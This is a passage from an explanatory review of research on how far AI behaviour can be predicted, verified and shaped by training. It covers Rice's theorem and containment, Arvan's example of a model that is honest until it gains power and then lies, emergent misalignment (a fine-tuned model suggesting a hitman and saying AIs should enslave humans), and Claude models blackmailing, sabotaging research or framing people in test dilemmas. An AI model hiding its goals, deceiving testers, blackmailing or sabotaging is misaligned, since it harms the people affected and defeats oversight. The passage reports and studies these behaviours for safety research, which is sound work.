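Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

The usual proof relies on the halting problem. Imagine that a checker could decide whether any program ever does harm. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when the old one stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence.

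Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same proof applies to calculators. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, but engineers build reliable calculators without such an algorithm. They can write a program that is easy to check, or use a checker that is sometimes inconclusive and reject any program it can't verify.

For example, suppose an AI controls a valve, and the last line of its code changes any setting below 0 to 0 and any setting above 100 to 100. If nothing else can move the valve, an engineer who doesn't understand the rest of the program can still prove that the setting will stay between 0 and 100, but can't predict the exact setting.

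Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think the theorem matters for advanced AI. A language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, and they see no promising way to build a highly intelligent system that can't. They put the burden of proof on developers. But real computers have limited time and memory, and anyone can run a deterministic program on a given input to find out what it does in its next million steps. The practical obstacle is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody has the computing resources to test them all, but that limit doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

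They also argue that no simple algorithm can forecast an individual agent's behavior with certainty. They reason that an agent can't be certain how its deliberation will end before it deliberates, but if such an algorithm existed, the agent could run it on itself and skip the deliberation. They suspect that this reflects a general tradeoff between intelligence and predictability, but acknowledge that they have no proof of one.

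They acknowledge that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since a person can be fairly sure of not eating ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. The argument also allows some forecasts made with certainty. For example, an agent that reads the valve program can know that the setting won't exceed 100 and still have to deliberate about what the setting should be.

### Arvan's argument about testing

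The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that no amount of testing can show that a language model is safe. He compares two rules a model might have learned: tell people the truth, or tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Every observation before that moment fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

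As pure logic, the argument applies to everything. An engineer could write the same pair of rules for a bridge, one in which it keeps standing and one in which it stands until a certain date and then falls. Philosophers call this problem Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". People trust bridges because they have reasons, besides the record of past crossings, to think that steel won't suddenly change its properties. Arvan's case therefore depends on whether training could plausibly produce a model that switches rules. He thinks it could, because a model with bad goals would do best by hiding them, and because models can often tell when someone is testing them. The bridge comparison only partly answers him, since a bridge has no goals to hide.

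For software, testers can also create some future conditions now. A program can react only to the information that reaches it, so they can set its clock forward and test how it behaves at a later date. But they can't safely give a model real control of a power grid, and a model may be able to distinguish a simulated grid from a real one.

Random sampling helps too. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests drawn from its actual conditions of use, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time in those conditions. The figure doesn't apply to conditions that the sample couldn't have included. Arvan is right that observations alone don't show how the system will behave there, so any forecast needs further assumptions.

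### What behavior reveals about a changed environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much an observer can forecast under one set of assumptions. The observer watches an agent in one environment and records how often each combination of circumstances and results occurs under each decision. The agent must have tried every decision at least occasionally. The observer can't look inside the agent and doesn't know the mechanisms of the environment.

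Bellot and colleagues assume the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world. Such a model gives each variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors, so it implies the effects of changing any variable. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer can see utility, $Y$, which runs from 0 to 1. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment.

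Now someone changes the environment by fixing a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. For two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, the preference gap is the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$ in the changed environment, according to the agent's model. Many models fit what the observer has seen, so the observer calculates the smallest gap across all of them. If this smallest gap is positive, the agent won't choose $d^*$. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

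When the agent knows nothing about the individual case before it decides, the observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if, for some other decision $d$,

$$P_d(z)\,E_d[Y\mid z]\;-\;\Big(P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]+1-P_{d^*}(z)\Big)>0.$$

$P_d(z)$ is how often $Z$ already had the value $z$ under decision $d$, and $E_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average utility in those cases. Fixing $Z$ at $z$ doesn't change those cases, so their average utility stays the same. In all other cases, the utility under the agent's model could be anything from 0 to 1. For these, the formula uses the worst value, 0, for $d$ and the best value, 1, for $d^*$.

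Their worked example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that keeps blood pressure at the higher level. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The table shows the results in the original environment and what two possible models imply for patients on the drug.

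| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Original results (A / B) | On the drug, model 1 (A / B) | On the drug, model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | Higher | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 3 | Lower | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 4 | Lower | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 5 | Lower | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
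| Share of good results | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit the original results perfectly, but an AI with model 1 would choose B and an AI with model 2 would choose A. Across all the models that fit, treatment A could succeed in 20% to 80% of patients on the drug, and treatment B in 40% to 100%. B's success rate minus A's therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any observations, the difference could lie between −1 and 1, so watching the AI narrows the range, but not enough for the observer to rule out either treatment.

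The forecast would be possible if the new condition had been more common in the old environment. Suppose that among patients who already have higher blood pressure, A still works for half and B for all, but these patients make up a share $s$ of the population. B then succeeds in at least a share $s$ of all patients on the drug, and A in at most $1-s/2$. Once $s$ exceeds two-thirds, every model that fits the data favors B.

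Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about $Z$ has changed, and not how, no past behavior can rule out any decision. This is close to Arvan's conclusion, but they also give the conditions under which it holds. Partial information about the change may not be enough to rule out a decision. If the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have higher blood pressure instead of 40%, and both the AI and the observer know this, Bellot and colleagues' bounds still don't exclude either treatment.

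Weaker assumptions widen the range further:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Smallest gap in favor of B | Smallest gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about the original environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A hidden goal that is met in at least 90% of good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A hidden goal with no known link to good results | −1 | −1 |

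In the last row, the observer has learned nothing. Errors in the agent's beliefs make the forecast less precise, but not knowing the agent's goal can make it useless.

These limits don't come from the agent being smarter than the observer, since the agent in the example only chooses between two treatments. Greater competence helps the observer, because an agent with more accurate beliefs about the original environment is easier to forecast in the new one. The remaining uncertainty is about how the agent's model fills in cases nobody has observed.

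### Recovering an agent's model of its environment

An observer who can set the agent's goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent performs well enough across a wide enough range of goals, the observer can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if an ideal agent would succeed 90% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 81% of the time.

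The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of attempts, and the observer wants to recover that number. The observer tells the agent to do one of two things:

- press a blue button, then try the door 100 times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- press a red button, then try the door 100 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The agent can't influence the door, so it should pick whichever result is more likely. With $k=29$ the best choice is red, which succeeds 54% of the time. With $k=30$ it is blue, which succeeds 55% of the time. The observer varies $k$, sees where the agent switches buttons, and infers that the door opens about 30% of the time. Only the first button press matters, so the observer never needs to see the agent try the door.

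A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point. If the true probability is $p$ and the observer's estimate is $\hat p$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p-p|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the door example, if each goal has 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.092 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and 0.068 when $\delta$ is 0.1. With 10,001 subgoals and $\delta$ at 0.1, it is at most 0.007. So the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because they can be optimal without encoding any of these probabilities.

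Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof covers agents that never act at random and can always see the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

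Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough when the agent doesn't randomize. An ideal agent would rather bet that the sticky door fails three times in a row (34%) than that it opens on the first attempt (30%), but it would rather bet that the door opens on the first attempt than that it fails four times in a row (24%). Those two answers place the probability of the door opening on the first attempt between about 27.6% and 31.8%.

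The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that can't see which state it is in can achieve them by wandering at random after its first choice, and it may not know when it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered.

As Richens and colleagues explain, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller doesn't act at random. The "model" in the theorem could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. People sometimes cite the theorem for the stronger claim that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to argue that a system able to control an advanced AI would be as complex and as hard to predict as the AI itself.

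### What a recovered model says about goals

The recovered model describes the environment, and the observer supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives actions from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from actions and a world model. Their method infers the world model from the actions and the goal. The theorem does not cover an agent that pursues a goal of its own instead of the ones the observer sets.

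Knowing an agent's world model reveals little about its goals. A chess program that tries to lose needs the same knowledge of the rules as one that tries to win. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses the information to make choices, or whether it plans at all.

An observer who does know the goal can use the model to forecast the outcome. The observer can calculate the best possible chance of success, and an agent with a known $\delta$ must come within that fraction of it. In the earlier case, the forecast would be a success rate between 81% and 90%, and the range would narrow as the agent improved. This quantifies Yudkowsky's claim that the results of competent agents are easier to foresee. The agent's actions may still be unpredictable, since several plans can be equally good.

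Forecasts of rare events are much less reliable. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound with 101 subgoals and $\delta$ at 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore perform well without having learned about rare accidents, which may matter most for safety.

The recovered model also doesn't solve the problem of the medical AI. It gives the probability of each next state, but if blood pressure and recovery change in the same step, it doesn't show whether one causes the other. That information is needed to forecast what the AI will choose for patients on the new drug.

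## Training experiments in which fixing one behavior changes another

The theorems on classifiers and text generators don't show how much of a tradeoff comes from the training method. When training improves one behavior but damages another, researchers can look for a method that keeps the improvement without the damage, which would show that the damage was avoidable.

### Coarse and fine detail in images

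Image classifiers provide the closest visual counterpart to the waterbed effect. An image is a sum of striped wave patterns, with wide stripes (low spatial frequencies) for smooth shading and narrow ones (high frequencies) for fine texture. Random noise changes every pixel independently, so it affects all frequencies equally, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the low ones.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images, while adversarial training makes small changes chosen to mislead the classifier as much as possible. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned only for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues tested each classifier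 on images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
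| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both made the classifier much better at handling grain and pixelation but much worse at handling fog. The losses can be larger when the distortion is severe. In the earlier experiment by Nicolas Ford and colleagues that prompted this one, adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85.66% to 55.29%.

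Yin and colleagues propose that both methods teach a classifier to ignore fine detail, so it relies more on coarse detail and makes more errors when the coarse detail is disturbed. Either kind of detail alone can be enough for fair accuracy. On ImageNet, networks given only blobs of color still classified more than 30% of images correctly, and networks given only fine detail, almost invisible to people, classified about 50% correctly.

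To test the explanation, they added a wave pattern of fixed strength to the images, one frequency at a time. The standard classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. When the images instead had random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard classifier made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

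### Testing for a fixed total

AutoAugment is an exception to the apparent pattern in which improving one behavior worsens another. It improved accuracy on unaltered images and on every type of corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations to keep the test fair.

Bode's integral adds up logarithms of sensitivity, and error rates can be summed the same way. If the sum of their logarithms were fixed over these corruptions, each method's error relative to standard training would have a geometric mean of 1. Calculated from the published accuracies, the mean is 0.76 for noise augmentation, 0.93 for adversarial training and 0.60 for AutoAugment. All three methods therefore reduce the total, including the two that clearly raise error on some corruptions.

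Fifteen corruptions are only a sample of the ways an image can be corrupted. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment made the classifier less robust at some individual frequencies, and they expect new blind spots to appear as methods improve.

Frequency also did not fully predict where accuracy would fall. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a classifier can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies.

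Two years later, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) used the tradeoff by training one network to resist high-frequency corruptions and another to resist low-frequency ones, then averaging their predictions. They trained the first network with a penalty on abrupt variation in the output of its first layer. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, this penalty cut the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on unaltered images from 11.8% to 14.8%. The averaged pair improved on corrupted images without losing accuracy on unaltered ones. It also outperformed an ordinary pair that used the same amount of computation, although any pair takes about twice as much computation to run as one network.

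These are early results on networks that are small by current standards. They still count against a fixed total.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Language models have many more behaviors that a fix can disturb. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and, separately, try to make them more truthful. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and applied two existing methods that adjust a model's internal activity to produce truer answers. Both methods also made the model answer harmful requests more often.

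They then built a simpler version of the same intervention by training a small add-on that made the model give false answers, and then applying it in reverse. The table shows the results as they increased the strength.

| Strength of the push toward truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
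| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Weak steering had almost no effect, good or bad. Any steering strong enough to make the model noticeably more truthful also broke its refusals. The steering theorem shows that weak steering causes only small losses when behaviors are unrelated, but truthfulness and refusal were related inside this model.

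Mahmoud and colleagues traced the connection to attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. They switched off each head in turn and recorded whether true or false answers became more likely, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Many of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. When they suppressed 20 of these shared heads, the model answered many more harmful requests. Suppressing such heads to reduce false answers will therefore weaken refusals too.

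A single head can carry several signals, however, and it may be possible to change one and leave another alone. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a head's activity into simpler features, to pick out the features specific to refusal. During later training, they removed the part of each update that would have changed those features. If $g$ is the update and $\Pi(g)$ is its projection onto the refusal features, the model receives

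$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi(g).$$

How much progress such a repair gives up depends on the angle $\theta$ between the protected features and $g$, the direction that improves the new task fastest. For a small step, the trimmed update keeps a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the progress, so it loses 3% at 80 degrees and 75% at 30 degrees. At zero degrees it makes no progress, and the tradeoff would be unavoidable for that network at that point in training.

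In practice, the loss was small. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model on harmless commonsense questions, which by itself can erode refusals:

| Training method | Average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tasks | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 76.4% | 2.9% |
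| Protected refusal features | 75.1% | 0.6% |

Protecting the refusal features preserved nearly all of LoRA's accuracy gain and prevented the damage to refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this fix on the truthfulness interventions that prompted their investigation. However, the protected model scored slightly higher than the original on TruthfulQA (36.5% against 34.8% with multiple-choice scoring) while its refusals held.

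### What defenses do to other risks

To find out how common such interactions are, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil*, collected 14 language models to which other researchers had applied one of 12 defenses. Each defense targeted safety (harmful content), fairness (social bias) or privacy (leaks of personal information). Meng and colleagues compared every defended model with its original on the two kinds of risk that its defense did not target, using three measures for each. Their results contain 84 comparisons:

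| Target of the defense | Another risk rose | Another risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (5 models) | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Fairness (4 models) | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy (5 models) | 16 | 3 | 11 |

Harm was the usual result, and it occurred far too often to be chance, since a 5% significance threshold would produce only about four false positives in 84 comparisons. But ten comparisons showed improvement. One safety-trained model, Beaver-7B, also became less biased on two of the three bias measures and stayed the same on the third. If the total across these risks were fixed, these gains would require matching losses elsewhere.

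Meng and colleagues report relative changes, which can make small effects look large. For example, a safety defense raised one model's rate of leaking email addresses by 52%, but how much this matters depends on how often the model leaked them before. More worryingly, some defenses improved the obvious measure of privacy while worsening a less visible one. Beaver-7B became much more likely to refuse direct requests for private information, yet it leaked slightly more email addresses in response to indirect prompts. A developer who checked only refusals would have concluded that privacy had improved.

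Here too, the researchers found shared components. In one Mistral model, about 458 neurons (0.1% of those examined) had the most influence on biased answers. Of these, 26 pushed bias and privacy leaks in opposite directions, so changing their activity to reduce one would tend to increase the other. If about as many neurons were selected for their influence on privacy leaks, two random sets of that size would share less than one neuron on average, so the overlap is not due to chance. Conflicting neurons were still a small share, always less than 10% of those that mattered for a given risk. Meng and colleagues suggest that future defenses could leave these neurons unchanged, but they haven't tested whether that works.

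### Emergent misalignment

The side effects found so far involve behaviors that seem at least loosely related to the one being trained. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a side effect that surprised researchers in the field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman, and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

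Betley and colleagues chose the questions to bring out the effect, used another language model to grade the answers, and left out incoherent answers, so the 20% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Their control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had requested it, so the effect must have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant. Hiding a security flaw from a trusting user implies malice, while supplying a requested example implies helpfulness. Other researchers later found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", and that this feature then becomes active on unrelated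 questions.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1. A separate group found that it grew with model size in two of three model families. At least for this kind of training, the more capable models departed further from what the developers had trained them to do. This is some of the clearest evidence for the weakest tradeoff claim, that among present systems the more capable ones tend to be less predictable.

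It is not evidence that the departure is unavoidable. Betley and colleagues looked at one simple remedy, stopping the training early. They checked a Qwen model every ten steps, and its misalignment began to separate from that of the secure-code control after about 40 steps, when the model had already learned part of the coding task. Misalignment and coding skill both kept increasing after that, so stopping early would sacrifice some of the skill. Other remedies they review work better. When researchers mixed good examples with the insecure code, misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Brief further training on harmless examples, even from a different field, removed much of the misalignment, as did suppressing the internal directions associated with it.

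### Keeping a lesson narrow

Sometimes developers want a model to learn from data that carries this kind of risk. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods for teaching a model the intended behavior without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They trained a small Qwen model to give bad medical advice, as a stand-in for a useful skill with a risky side effect, and tried to keep it well behaved on everything else. They allowed each method only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, because in practice developers can't write examples for every situation.

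Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help, and slightly reduced good behavior elsewhere. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. Two methods improved this tradeoff the most. One adds a penalty, applied only on the good examples, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The other, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Neither removed the tradeoff, though longer training with the divergence penalty reduced it further.

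In their other experiment, the risk was harder to notice. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some, the user asked for the answer, and in others, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked whether it was right. The model improved at arithmetic, including related problems not in the training data, but it also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. Gradient projection, which trims each update much as Mahmoud and colleagues did, worked best here, but the results varied widely across six training runs.

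A toy experiment shows how unevenly the effects of training can spread. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model a rule for choosing a color from a point's position and a trigger word, then trained it to reverse the rule for words naming positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples for a single meaningless string restored much of the accuracy on other meaningless strings. Examples with negative emotions restored accuracy slowly and rarely helped other categories.

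The frontier in these experiments held for fixed resources, namely the methods tested with a few hundred examples. In the medical experiment, a more diverse set of good examples gave better results. Azarbal and colleagues chose data with flaws that a careful reader could have spotted, so subtler flaws might be harder to contain.

### Making good behavior spread

Good behavior learned in narrow training might spread to other situations, as bad behavior can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on Claude models. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The table shows how that rate changed after various kinds of additional training.

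| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the test the AI itself had to act. Training on the advice data still matched the best of the other methods with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did best on a broader audit of the model's behavior, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like dilemmas can be risky, because the problem remains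 but the test no longer detects it.

The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

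These results fit well with emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code led to other bad behavior when the code implied bad intentions, and training on good conduct generalized when the model also learned the reasons for it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It trained two models, each on documents describing a different set of values, and then gave both the same alignment training. The two models generalized to different values. How training generalizes therefore depends partly on what the model learned earlier, which developers can influence.

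Their influence is still limited. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used older models and a few families of tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at the same company, so his judgment probably draws on much more experience than the published experiments provide. His view is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, since a method can work well on blackmail dilemmas and still fail elsewhere.

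### How side effects differ from a conserved quantity

The side effects of training can be harmful, harmless or helpful, and their size depends on the data, the method and what the model has already learned. They have no fixed total like the one in Bode's integral, which no controller design can reduce.

That makes side effects easier to avoid than the waterbed effect but, in one respect, harder to predict. Engineers who know that the sensitivity has to rise somewhere will look for where, but no theorem would lead a developer who fine-tunes a model on code to check its views on slavery. Checking everything quickly becomes a lot of work, because 100 behaviors that could each affect the others give 9,900 possible effects to measure. Each repair described here also began with someone noticing the damage or knowing which behavior to protect.

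The practical difficulty is therefore forecasting how training will change a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues call for a science of alignment that can predict when training will cause misbehavior, and Lindsey says one reason for his team's current work is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

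## Repeated-run measurements of consistency in language models and agents

The simplest test of predictability is to give a model the same task many times and compare the results. Two large studies from 2026 did this, and both found cases in which more capable models looked less consistent. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always fails a task is perfectly consistent, and as models improve they usually succeed sometimes before they succeed every time.

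### Dividing errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how very capable AI is likely to fail. It might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats on every run, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

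Hägele and colleagues applied this formula to repeated runs of one trained model, whereas statisticians usually apply it to many models, each trained on a different sample of data. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 all of its error comes from variation between runs.

If a model's code passes a pass-or-fail software test with probability $p$, the total error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so for a single test it equals $p$, the success rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed.

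At best, an observer who knows the success rate can expect a Brier score equal to this variance. The unpredictability of a model's results therefore depends on the size of the variance, not on the variance's share of the error.

Hägele and colleagues used several kinds of task:

- GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of graduate-level science and of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which an agent's code must pass unit tests.
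- Questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, with and without answers to choose from.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. In a check with 100 answers per question, the averages over all questions had stabilized by about 30 answers, but the estimates for individual questions may not have.

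On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on these tests therefore includes both chance variation in the model's answers and variation caused by changing the examples. The latter reflects a lack of robustness rather than a lack of consistency.

### Errors after longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found the most regular pattern when they sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On the science questions, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took.

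Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer, so bias is undefined for them. Hägele and colleagues instead measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and this variation also tended to grow with longer reasoning. The multiple-choice safety questions are weaker evidence because the published results omit question sets without a noticeable trend.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, but harder questions could have made their errors more consistent. If a software problem is far beyond an agent's ability, for example, every run fails and error-incoherence is zero. On the long SWE-bench tasks, however, the agents failed more tests, and a larger share of those failures would have disappeared on a second run.

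To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the 30 answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. The same was true of runs with more actions on SWE-bench.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that longer reasoning would produce more varied answers for any reasoner, not just a language model, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

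In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning each model was allowed, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that longer reasoning does little by itself to raise error-incoherence. An unusually long attempt may instead reflect the model's uncertainty, and if so, a user could treat it as a warning that another run might end differently. They did not investigate the mechanism.

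### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

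Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more predictable. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67% because variance makes up most of the smaller total error. But the variance has more than halved, so the larger model's results differ less between runs.

The same arithmetic can produce opposite trends on easy and hard questions, as two constructed sets of 100 pass-or-fail questions show. In the easy set, both models always fail the same five questions, and the success rate on each of the other 95 rises from 80% for the smaller model to 99% for the larger. In the hard set, the success rate on every question rises from 20% to 80%.

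| Questions | Model | Overall success rate | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Smaller | 76% | 0.15 | 63% |
| Easy | Larger | 94% | 0.01 | 16% |
| Hard | Smaller | 20% | 0.16 | 20% |
| Hard | Larger | 80% | 0.16 | 80% |

On the easy questions, the larger model makes far fewer occasional errors than the smaller one, and most of its remaining errors come from five questions it never gets right. On the hard questions, the larger model fails occasionally, while the smaller one almost always fails. The larger model's error-incoherence on these questions is four times as high, although the variance is the same for both models.

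In the revised blog post that accompanies their paper, Hägele and colleagues state that bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistent error) both fall as models get larger. Larger models were therefore generally more consistent, as measured by variance. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so inconsistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

### A model that imitates an optimizer

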